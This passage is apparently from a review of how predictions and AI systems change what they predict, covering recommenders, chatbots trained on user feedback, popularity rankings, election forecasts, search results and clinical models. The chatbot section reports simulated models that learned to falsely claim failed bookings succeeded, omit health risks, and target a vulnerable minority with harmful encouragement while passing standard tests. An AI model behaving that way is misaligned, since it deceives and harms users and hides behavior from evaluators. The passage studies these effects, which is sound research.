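The second recommender had the highest engagement, but what it led users to choose would have had no value to them under their original tastes. The third had about 30% less engagement than the second but kept users much closer to both baselines. The first recommender, which didn't plan ahead, also shifted tastes in the same direction as the second, though less.

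Those figures use the simulated users' true tastes, which no real platform could know. When Carroll and colleagues used their trained model's estimates instead, the penalized recommender still ranked above the unpenalized one, but the model overestimated the unpenalized one's score. For unpenalized recommenders trained on the model's simulated users, it estimated a combined score of 7.2 when the true score was 3.4. A company that used such a model to set a safety threshold could therefore approve a system it should reject.

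The penalty also discourages changes that users would welcome, such as a growing interest in jazz, if random recommendations would not have produced them. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution. The method requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices. They also deliberately chose a simulation in which the recommender would benefit from steering users.

### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

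Language models can adapt what they say to each user, which gives them more ways to influence a rating than a recommender has. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one scenario, a user asks the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. Simulated users rated the chatbot poorly when it admitted the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to ask whether the trip was a good idea.

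Another scenario is closer to an adviser who earns credit by changing a client's decision. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a pleasant experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, since few people would reward a chatbot in this way.

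They therefore simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged things like drug abuse. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else proper advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored the same as the original model.

Precautions had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, the chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the data, had little effect on the harmful behavior in the therapy scenario but improved the chatbot's test scores. The researchers rewarded only one or two turns of conversation, and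 training became unstable when they tried to reward up to ten, so the experiment provides little evidence about slow, long-term influence.

### What later studies found

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a similar pattern in language models trained to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. Training raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In simulated elections, it raised vote share by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On simulated social media, it raised engagement by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. The models behaved this way even when explicitly told to stay truthful.

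Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, examined the timing of the rating. Their shopping assistant knows the features of three products, and the customer has to ask about them. The advice is worth −1 if the customer buys a product that lacks the feature they need, 0 if they buy nothing, and up to 1, depending on the price, if they buy a suitable product. When simulated customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, training made them steadily more satisfied, but the real value of the advice fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, although none of the three did.

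Liang and colleagues then showed the customers a simulated outcome of their purchase before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and value rose together, and assistants trained this way also did better in a study with human participants. The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said about the product. A sales pitch can change which television people buy but not what the television can display. If the advice changed the outcome, as in a bank run, the adviser would still get credit for causing it, even with a later rating.

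*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. Users can add a heart emoji to a reply, and they do so about once in every thousand messages. The researchers trained one model to predict hearts and used its predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train the chatbot. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a moderate emphasis on hearts in training raised their frequency by 9.7%, and a strong emphasis raised it by 28%.

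The replies became more cheerful, and training too heavily for hearts produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Helpfulness and safety scores fell as the emphasis on hearts increased. The heart predictor also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, since users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. These effects were much milder than those Williams and colleagues saw in simulation, but average helpfulness and safety scores could easily miss harmful behavior aimed at 2% of users.

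Researchers disagree about how much training on human approval contributes to sycophancy, chatbots' habit of agreeing with people. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that such training increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text seldom dropped an answer just because a user objected, but every version with further training did so. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy mainly to the initial training on text and to fine-tuning on sample answers, rather than to the later training on people's preferences.

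The last two findings are compatible if models learn to agree with users by imitating the sample answers. A chatbot that agrees with its users may therefore be copying a style, without having learned that agreement earns approval. Comparing versions of one model trained with and without user feedback, as Han and colleagues did, gives better evidence of which is true.

### Simulated users and real ones

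Like the tests of retraining with invented reactions, these simulations show that a mechanism works if users respond as assumed, but not how common such users are. Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only a small minority of users to be easy to manipulate. That makes the assumption easier to believe, but researchers would still have to find out whether this minority exists and whether a chatbot could identify its members from real conversations.

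Using a language model to play the user doesn't solve this problem. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared chatbots' conversations with people and with simulated users. With people, more sycophancy from either side led to more from the other. With simulated users, the chatbot became less sycophantic when the user became more so. Simulated users also started out more sycophantic than the chatbots, whereas people started out less so. A developer who relied on those simulations would have expected the loop to dampen itself, but with people it grew stronger.

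## Experiments in which people saw altered predictions or rankings

Randomized experiments can measure how strongly people react to predictions, which researchers have to assume when they run simulations. In these experiments, researchers usually show one group a false prediction or an altered ranking, and show another group the original version or nothing.

Most of these experiments altered a ranking or a popularity count instead of an explicit forecast. A song's download count records only past choices, but someone who sees a high count may treat it as a forecast that they will like the song too.

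### The artificial music market

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Visitors chose songs from a list, rated each from one to five stars while listening, and could then download it. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight separate "worlds". Every song started with no downloads, and each world counted only its own visitors' downloads.

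Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among visitors who saw no counts. In all eight worlds, the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so. The counts also made success harder to predict, which the researchers measured by averaging the difference in a song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. For example, a song with 2%, 5% and 8% of the downloads in three worlds would have an average difference of four percentage points. The differences between worlds were larger than those between random halves of the group that saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

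The worlds had the same songs and similar audiences, so a forecaster could not have predicted which songs would succeed in a particular world by learning more about either. Salganik and colleagues suggest that this is why experts so often fail to predict hits. Like the bank with three correct forecasts, the market can reach several outcomes from the same starting conditions.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors who saw the download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, and both inequality and unpredictability were greater. Some of that increase may come from position, since people who start at the top of a list would also favor the leading songs. Position can't explain the first experiment's results, because the order was random, so the counts must have had some influence of their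 own.

Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics. They also suspect that their experiment weakened it by offering a short list of songs, letting visitors take part only once and preventing them from sharing opinions.

### When the popularity ranking was false

That experiment used true counts, but in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested false ones in a similar market with 12,207 participants. They let real download counts build up and then reversed the ranking in some worlds, so that the most popular song appeared with the count of the least popular one, and vice versa. New downloads then added to the false counts.

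Songs that the researchers had wrongly presented as popular kept attracting downloads, and most of those wrongly presented as unpopular stayed less popular. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so the full reversed ranking did not last. The false counts also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall. This is the ranking experiment closest to Merton's bank, because the popularity shown was false when people first saw it and their response made it true for most songs.

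Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalyzed data from the music market and offered an explanation for the results. They separated each visitor's choice of which song to listen to from the decision whether to download it. Other people's choices affected which songs visitors listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

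A false ranking can therefore hide a good song, but it can't make people who hear the song dislike it. Whether the song recovers depends on how much better it is. Suppose a site offers two songs, and a false ranking leads 75 of every 100 visitors to listen to the worse one and 25 to the better one:

| Share of listeners who download the better and worse songs | Downloads of the better song | Downloads of the worse song |
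|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% and 30% | 12.5 | 22.5 |

In the first case, the better song gains five downloads on its rival for every 100 visitors and eventually overtakes it. In the second, the worse song's false lead grows. The ranking gives the worse song three times as many listeners, so the better song recovers only if its listeners are more than three times as likely to download it as the worse song's listeners are to download theirs. This fits the finding that only the very best songs regained their popularity.

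Krumme was more optimistic about the long run. According to MIT News' *Finding good music social networks*, she expected high-quality songs to rise even on sites that rank songs by downloads, though it could take a long time. This is plausible for a long list, because a song needs to overtake only the one just above it, which gets slightly more attention.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* argues that a better option can also overcome a false lead in popularity if enough people resist following others. Suppose that in the second case above, only 20 of every 100 visitors follow the ranking and the other 80 divide evenly between the songs. The better song then gets 20 downloads from 40 listeners, while its rival gets 18 from 60.

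### False votes and false predicted ratings

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested a much smaller manipulation on a real website in 2013. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* describes the site as a news aggregator similar to Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with one false up-vote, one false down-vote, or neither, as a control. Because the assignment was random, differences in the comments' quality could not explain differences in their final scores.

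The false up-vote made the first person to see a comment 32% more likely to vote it up. If 5 in 100 first readers would normally have voted a comment up, the false vote would raise that to between 6 and 7. Later readers did not cancel the advantage. *Meta*, a forum post that quotes the study, notes that they voted these comments down about as often as comments in the control group. The false up-vote raised final ratings by 25% on average, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Social influence bias*. The size of the effect depended on the topic.

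Unlike a false up-vote, a false down-vote was not self-fulfilling. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, a review of research on online behavior, it made readers more likely to vote a comment down but increased up-votes by even more. These comments ended with slightly higher scores than the control group, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers' explanation was that a false vote of either kind led more people to vote, and that people on the site generally preferred to vote up.

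This asymmetry may not hold on sites where people like to criticize. On this site, readers could correct a low score only if they saw the comment. If a site hid comments with negative scores, most of the readers who might have raised those scores would not see them.

Recommender systems often show people a predicted rating before asking for their own. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) altered these predictions and found that people's ratings moved toward the prediction shown, whether or not it was accurate. People could still detect a system that manipulated its predictions.

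When a prediction shifts users' opinions, it also changes how accurate the system appears. Suppose someone would have given a film three stars, but sees a prediction of four and gives it three and a half. The site records an error of half a star instead of a full star, and if it trains on the new rating, it will overestimate how much this person likes such films. An evaluator could avoid the problem by collecting some ratings before showing any predictions.

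### Election forecasts and the decision to vote

A forecast that one candidate will almost certainly win could discourage people from voting. In a standard model of turnout, a person votes if

P × B + D > C,

where P is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit of winning, D is the sense of civic duty, and C is the cost of voting. A one-sided forecast lowers P.

News reports traditionally gave a candidate's expected share of the vote, but many now give the chance of winning, which is usually a much more extreme number. For example, an expected share of 52% with a standard error of two points implies an 84% chance of winning (Gelman, 2020, *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*). In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested how people respond to the two formats.

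In their first study, 4,151 members of a survey panel read about an imaginary Senate race in which one candidate shared most of their views. Some respondents saw that candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the equivalent chance of winning, and some saw both. The table shows the average answers when the candidate was well ahead:

| What respondents saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they estimated |
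|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw a candidate's chance of winning expected a landslide. When estimating the candidate's vote share, about one in eleven of those who saw only this number repeated it or gave a number within one point of it. The forecast's format had no clear effect on whether respondents said they would vote. About 93% in every group said they would.

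In the second study, 1,171 people played five rounds. In each round, they joined one of two teams and saw a forecast that the researchers had chosen at random. Voting cost $1, and each person won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. People voted 3.4 percentage points less often (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the forecast chance of winning was 20 points away from even, and 6.9 points less often (3.6 to 10.2) when it was 40 points away. Changes in the expected vote share had no detectable effect.

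Players weren't simply trying to make the most money. A deciding vote was worth $4, the difference between winning $2 and losing $2, so paying $1 to vote made financial sense only if the chance of deciding the result was above 25%. The chance is rarely that high with more than a few players. Westwood and colleagues think people responded to a rougher sense of whether their vote might matter.

Lower turnout does not by itself make a forecast self-defeating. Suppose 52% of voters support the leading candidate and 60% of each side would normally turn out. If a forecast giving the leader a 90% chance of winning reduced turnout by 6.9 percentage points on both sides, the leader would still get 52% of the vote. If it reduced turnout only among the leader's supporters, the leader would get 48.9% and lose.

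The evidence that forecasts affect the two sides differently is mixed. In the survey, seeing a chance of winning increased people's certainty much more when their preferred candidate was ahead. Westwood and colleagues also found that in 2016, American media with liberal audiences covered these forecasts more, and most of the forecasts favored Hillary Clinton. But in the voting game, they found no sign that the forecast affected one side more than the other. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper*, they acknowledge that their work can't establish whether forecasts played a decisive role in the 2016 election.

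### Objections to the turnout experiments

Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that people in the survey were underconfident, not overconfident. Gelman wrote that he saw no evidence for this, but the survey provides some. People who saw an 87% chance of winning put the chance at about 70%, though those who saw only the vote share put it at about 60%, even further from the correct figure. Both sides are partly right, because people who saw the probability underestimated the chance of winning but greatly overestimated the margin. Whether the forecast keeps them from voting depends on which of these beliefs they act on. Silver also objected that real forecasts come with headlines and other context.

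Oleg Urminsky, who studied the same question with Lucy Shen, accepted that showing people a candidate's chance of winning makes a race look less close. But when they combined four studies with 854 participants, they found no significant effect on voting intentions. Urminsky added that people misjudge the margin most in races that aren't close, where a great many people would have to stay at home to change the result. People who see only the expected vote share, however, underestimate the leader's chance of winning.

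Messing replied that an experiment can't detect a fall in stated intentions to vote if nearly everyone says they will, and that voting in the game at least cost something. Gelman judged the findings on intentions too imprecise to be conclusive. He was generally skeptical that small interventions have large effects on behavior, but noted that a small effect could decide a close election. He did not know whether forecasts had decided one.

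Studies of real turnout give more direct evidence, though they concern polls and early results more often than forecasts. Westwood and colleagues cite research on French overseas territories where people used to vote after exit polls had come out. A comparison with turnout under a different voting schedule suggested that knowing the exit polls reduced turnout by 12 percentage points. They also cite field experiments in which campaigns told people about polls showing a closer race. Telephone calls increased turnout among the people they reached, but postcards had no detectable effect, possibly because many people never read them.

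A mistaken forecast in 2018 may have changed traders' beliefs about an election when it could have little effect on the outcome, because people had already voted. On the night of the US House elections, FiveThirtyEight misread partial results in its live forecast and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping their majority. Their odds on a betting site rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose briefly. Westwood and colleagues attribute these movements to the forecast, although traders could also have been reacting to the same partial results.

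### Rearranged search results

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured the performative power of a search engine, meaning how far it can change what people click on by changing its results. The question was central to a European antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring Google's own shopping comparison service over competitors', and the European Union's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024.

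Outside researchers can't change Google's algorithm, so they built a browser extension called Powermeter. When a participant searched, the extension hid the page for around 40 milliseconds while it chose an arrangement at random and moved or hid some of the results. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites people visited. If someone repeated a search, they saw the same arrangement. Early testers gave no sign of noticing the changes.

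Over five months, 85 people made 45,625 usable clicks, almost 99% of them on Google. In the original order, the top result received 43% of clicks. Moving it down one place reduced its share to 24%, and moving it down two reduced it to about 16%. Moving the second result down one place reduced its clicks by 39%.

In every arrangement, the top result received the most clicks on average. If a search engine ranked results by clicks, the clicks would therefore support whichever order it had already used. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe the rankings as close to performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the resulting clicks would leave the order unchanged. Quality still had some influence, since Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the original second or third result did when the extension moved it there.

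Ads and shopping boxes also drew clicks away from ordinary results. The next table covers searches for which Google displayed a shopping box. It shows how many clicks the top ordinary result lost compared with a page where the extension had hidden the extra items:

| Change to the page | Share of clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|
| Add the shopping box | 23% |
| Add the box and ads | 44% |
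| Add the box and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add the box and ads, and move the result down one place | 66% |

These figures are less certain than the others because such searches produced only 3.2% of the clicks, which the researchers divided among several arrangements.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show how an investigator could use the last figure. Suppose 80% of a shopping site's visitors from search engines come through Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is one of the top two ordinary results. Suppose also that the effect is a fifth smaller than 66%, to allow for the weaker effect on the second result. Google could then redirect

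0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

of the site's search traffic. A large effect on each page is therefore not enough to give a search engine much power over a site. The site must also depend on that search engine for many of its visitors.

The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted personally, so they may not represent the public. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a move of two places. More seriously, the experiment measured the response to one search at a time. If Google permanently put worse results first, some users might learn to scroll further or change search engines. The Commission had to stop its own experiment on Bing after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

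### How large the influence is and how long it lasts

The effects range from a few percentage points in the voting game to about two thirds of a top result's clicks in online search. The measures differ too much for a strict ranking, but influence appears greatest when following the prediction takes little effort and people know little about their options. Clicking the first search result is easy, and few people have an opinion about a page they have never seen. By contrast, most people already know whether they intend to vote. Urminsky and Shen note that in presidential elections, many people decide before they see any forecast.

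An influence on one person's choice can last if a system records the choice and shows it to the next person. The false up-vote raised comments' final scores because later readers could see each new vote. Powermeter rearranged one participant's page without changing what anyone else saw, so its effects could not build up. If a search engine learned from the altered clicks, a brief change to the order could still affect its rankings after the experiment ended.

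Whether quality corrects a false ranking depends partly on whether people judge items for themselves. Krumme and colleagues found that listeners in the music market judged songs for themselves once they had heard them. But Cosley and colleagues found that a false prediction also changed the ratings people gave, so what others appear to think can still influence people after they have tried something. One difference is that visitors have to want a song to download it, whereas a rating requires no commitment and the number on the screen is an easy starting point.

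Correcting an altered ranking also requires someone to notice the misranked item. The best songs recovered because some visitors still listened to them at the bottom of the ranking. With thousands of songs instead of 48, a good song at the bottom might have had no listeners.

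## Clinical prediction models that alter the care they inform

Visitors to the music market could correct a false ranking by trying a song near the bottom, but doctors rarely get a similar chance to correct a false prediction. If they withhold a treatment and the patient dies, nobody learns whether the treatment would have worked.

Medical predictions can bring about or prevent the outcomes they forecast. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case of each. In the first, a hospital has a scarce machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body, and offers it only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they stop getting the machine and more of them die. When the model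 is retrained on the new records, it predicts a 0% chance for these patients. In the second case, a model warns that a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will soon have dangerously low blood pressure. Staff give fluids and a steroid, the blood pressure holds, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

Whether a prediction is self-defeating or self-fulfilling depends on which patients get the treatment. Doctors give cholesterol drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and if the drugs work, those predictions tend to be self-defeating. When a treatment is scarce or hard on the patient, doctors may keep it for people who are expected to do well, and predictions of a poor outcome then tend to be self-fulfilling.

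An accurate forecast can also be dangerous when it guides care. *Prediction, Projection and Performativity* (Genin and Zezulka) discusses a pneumonia model from the 1990s that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. This matched the records because hospitals often sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model's scores to decide whom to send home could have sent home patients who needed that care to survive.

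### Accurate models that harm patients

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) examined when such harm would go unnoticed. Researchers usually judge a clinical model by how well it separates patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. The standard measure is the AUC (area under the curve). For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor was given a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

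Their two definitions compare the periods before and after doctors start using the model:

- A model is self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises.
- A model is harmful to a group of patients if the group's outcomes become worse than they were under the old treatment policy.

This sense of "self-fulfilling" is unusual, because it concerns how well the model separates patients and not whether its forecasts made themselves true.

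The main result is that a model can be self-fulfilling and harmful at once. The proof assumes that the model divides patients into two groups and that doctors used to treat either everyone or no one. Once they use the model, they treat only one group, while the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for the group with better predicted outcomes, the model's AUC cannot fall. If they previously treated everyone, the other group loses a treatment that worked. The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy on the old records, so even a highly accurate model can cause this harm.

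Suppose a treatment raises survival from 10% to 30% in group 1 and from 55% to 60% in group 2, and there are 100 patients in each group:

| Who gets the treatment | Survivors in group 1 | Survivors in group 2 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30 | 60 | 0.65 |
| Only group 2 | 10 | 60 | 0.77 |
| Only group 1 | 30 | 55 | 0.63 |
| No one | 10 | 55 | 0.76 |

A hospital that treats everyone trains a model, which correctly forecasts survival of 30% for group 1 and 60% for group 2. Doctors decide that treating group 1 is not worthwhile and stop, so 20 more patients in every 100 of that group die. The AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.77 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart, and anyone monitoring it would think the model had improved. If the hospital could afford to treat only one group, treating group 1 would have led to 5 extra deaths per 100 patients in group 2, instead of 20 per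 100 in group 1, but the AUC would have fallen.

The AUC can be just as misleading about a good policy. If a hospital that treated no one starts treating group 1 because the model predicts poor outcomes for that group, the hospital saves 20 lives, but the AUC drops from 0.76 to 0.63. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might stop using the model.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a medical reason why the patients with the worst forecasts might benefit most from radiotherapy. Fast-growing tumors kill sooner but respond better to it. A cancer center that wants to spare dying patients needless side effects might reserve radiotherapy for those with the longest expected survival. It would then be treating patients who gain little instead of those who would gain more.

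A calibration check would catch the problem in the two-group example, since the model forecasts 30% survival for group 1 and only 10% survive. But a model that saves lives fails the same check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records and remains calibrated after doctors act on it, it has not changed anyone's chances, because each group either gets the same treatment as before or is neither helped nor harmed by the change. An evaluator therefore has to check whether patients did better or worse than forecast, and whether something else, such as sicker patients arriving, could explain the difference. Retraining would hide the evidence of harm, because the new forecast for group 1 would be a well-calibrated 10%, which would make withholding treatment look even more reasonable.

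In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. In some of these cases, the treatment helped one group and hurt the other. The simulations don't measure how often this happens in hospitals, where doctors seldom treat everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave mixed treatment policies and models with more than two groups to future work.

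### When doctors withdraw life support

The most detailed evidence of self-fulfilling forecasts in medicine concerns doctors' judgments about patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Most of these patients who die in the hospital die after doctors limit or withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome. Researchers then use those deaths to measure how well tests predict death.

Suppose 100 patients have a bad test result, and 10 of them would recover if treatment continued. Doctors trust the test and withdraw life support from 90 patients, including nine of those ten. A study of the records finds one recovery among 100 bad results and reports an error rate of 1%, although the true rate is 10%. Leaving out the 90 patients does not reliably correct the error rate. If doctors had continued treatment only for the ten most promising patients, five of them might have recovered, and the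 test would have seemed wrong half the time.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many patients might have recovered. Of 2,391 patients treated at one center in Pittsburgh, 620 regained consciousness and left the hospital alive. Another 340 were brain-dead or still unresponsive when they were discharged. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest, when doctors might already have limited treatment. Groups of three or four experts reviewed each of these 1,431 cases, and each expert estimated the patient's chance of recovery with continued life support:

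| Estimated chance of recovery | Cases where at least one expert put it this high | Cases where every expert did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The median estimate was below 1%, so continued treatment would probably not have saved most of these patients. But the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Experts from the treating hospital also gave lower estimates than outsiders. All the experts had gained their experience in a field where doctors often withdraw treatment, so their judgments may contain the bias that the study was meant to measure.

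The timing of the decisions is more worrying. Doctors who withdrew life support because they expected severe brain damage did so within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest in a quarter of cases, but half of the patients who recovered took more than 47 hours to wake up.

Studies of patients who stayed on life support avoid much of this guesswork. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals. All were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, meaning moderate disability at worst.

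Single tests were sometimes wrong about these patients. Of 29 who had their reflexes tested in the first week and later had a good outcome, five had no pupil or corneal reflexes, which is a bad sign. By the end of the second week, this was true of only one of the 33. No patient with two or more bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome. This supports the guidelines' advice to combine several tests and suggests that early withdrawal is not the main reason the combined tests look accurate.

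The study was too small to show that the combined tests never fail. Even if they wrongly predicted a poor outcome for 9% of patients who would recover, a sample of 33 such patients would contain no errors about one time in twenty. Goetze and colleagues also excluded 39 patients because doctors withdrew life support early. These patients' test results were similar to or worse than those of patients who did badly, so probably few of them would have recovered. The doctors and families of the 101 patients knew the test results, which could have influenced later care.

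Evidence about brain injuries more generally is similar. The review *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* cites a study in which 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible coma score had a favorable outcome six months later. It also mentions patients who recovered well after hospitals delayed withdrawing life support to arrange organ donation. The Neurocritical Care Society, a professional association, recommends waiting at least 72 hours before deciding whether to withdraw life support.

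It is less clear whether waiting changes how many patients lose life support. In *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest*, Lagebrant analyzed 1,829 patients from a large trial of temperature control. Doctors withdrew life support from 36% of patients who had a formal assessment under the trial's rules and from 36% of those who did not. The median time to withdrawal was 141 hours in the first group and 53 hours in the second. The equal percentages don't prove that waiting makes no difference, because the trial did not assign the assessments at random, and patients who died or woke up early would not have needed one.

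Newer trials are designed to keep early forecasts from becoming self-fulfilling. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for the TEMP-CARE trial, bars doctors from withdrawing life support because of a presumed poor outcome until after a formal assessment, which takes place at least 72 hours after the patient enters the trial. An outside doctor who doesn't know which treatment the patient received makes the assessment and gives no advice on withdrawing life support. The treating doctors still act on the forecast, so the rules reduce the bias from self-fulfilling forecasts but cannot remove it.

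A model trained on hospital records would learn from deaths that followed withdrawal of treatment as if the illness alone had caused them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. This would weaken the feedback loop but give more weight to patients whose doctors had a reason to continue treatment, so the model might become too optimistic about everyone else.

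### Models that seem to fail because they work

When doctors succeed in preventing what a model predicts, the model can look inaccurate, as Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) warned. The better the model and the treatments it prompts work, the faster the model will appear to get worse. Suppose a model correctly gives a certain type of patient a 40% risk of septic shock. Staff treat these patients early, and only 10% go into shock. The model now seems to overstate the risk by 30 percentage points. If the treatment had not worked, the forecast would still look accurate.

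Retraining removes the apparent error by lowering the forecast to 10%. If staff then stop giving these patients early treatment, the share who go into shock will return to 40%. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions and correctly identifies a drug as dangerous. Doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer of them need emergency care. A new score fitted to the patients' original prescriptions and later outcomes will underestimate the drug's danger. Similarly, a successful flu vaccination campaign can make flu look too mild to vaccinate against.

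Liley and colleagues studied what happens when a hospital keeps replacing its score in this way, assuming that doctors do more for patients with higher scores. Like the retrained charity and flood forecasts, the score either settles or ends up alternating between two values. Even a score that settles can be a poor guide to who needs treatment.

For example, suppose patient A's risk is 40% without treatment, and more intensive treatment lowers it, so that

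real risk = 0.4 − 0.5 × score.

Patient B's risk is 30% with or without treatment. The first model scores patient A at 40% and B at 30%, so A gets more attention. After repeated retraining, A's score settles at about 27% while B's stays at 30%, so staff then give more attention to B, whom treatment does not help.

Liley and colleagues also show that a better statistical method can perform worse once doctors act on its scores. A hospital that compared the results might therefore reject a real improvement.

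Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated how large these effects could be in a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results for three scenarios:

| Scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
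| A hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then trains a new one that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients left unflagged among those who will not have the outcome, so lower specificity means more false alarms. It probably falls because the new records include patients with alarming signs whom staff saved by acting on a warning, which makes the retrained model worse at distinguishing such patients from those who will die.

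The second scenario shows that one model can distort the data for another. Kidney injury can lead to death, so a model that helps prevent it also changes which patients die, and therefore the data for a model that predicts death.

These figures depend on how the researchers simulated the effect of predictions on care. Evidence from real hospitals is harder to obtain, partly because few of these models are in use. A model's score can also fall for several reasons in a real hospital. During the first wave of Covid-19, one hospital temporarily turned off its sepsis alerts because changes in patients and care had altered the alert patterns. Retraining is sensible if the patients have changed, but wrong if the model is preventing the outcomes it predicts. Liley and colleagues note that hospitals may not be able to tell which has happened from older records alone, and would generally have to measure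 patients' conditions more often to find out.

### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

One remedy is to predict the outcome under each treatment option. In the two-group example, doctors would see that treatment raises survival from 10% to 30% in group 1 and from 55% to 60% in group 2. They would have no reason to think treating group 1 was pointless.

Lenert and colleagues had recommended that models include the treatments patients receive as well as their outcomes. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, replied that this was not enough, and argued that a model used for warnings should first estimate what would happen without treatment, and then under each available treatment. Otherwise, it will classify some high-risk patients as low-risk because doctors successfully treated similar patients in the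 past. The problem can exist before a hospital deploys its first model, because most prediction models come from data in which some patients had already received the treatment in question, according to *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025).

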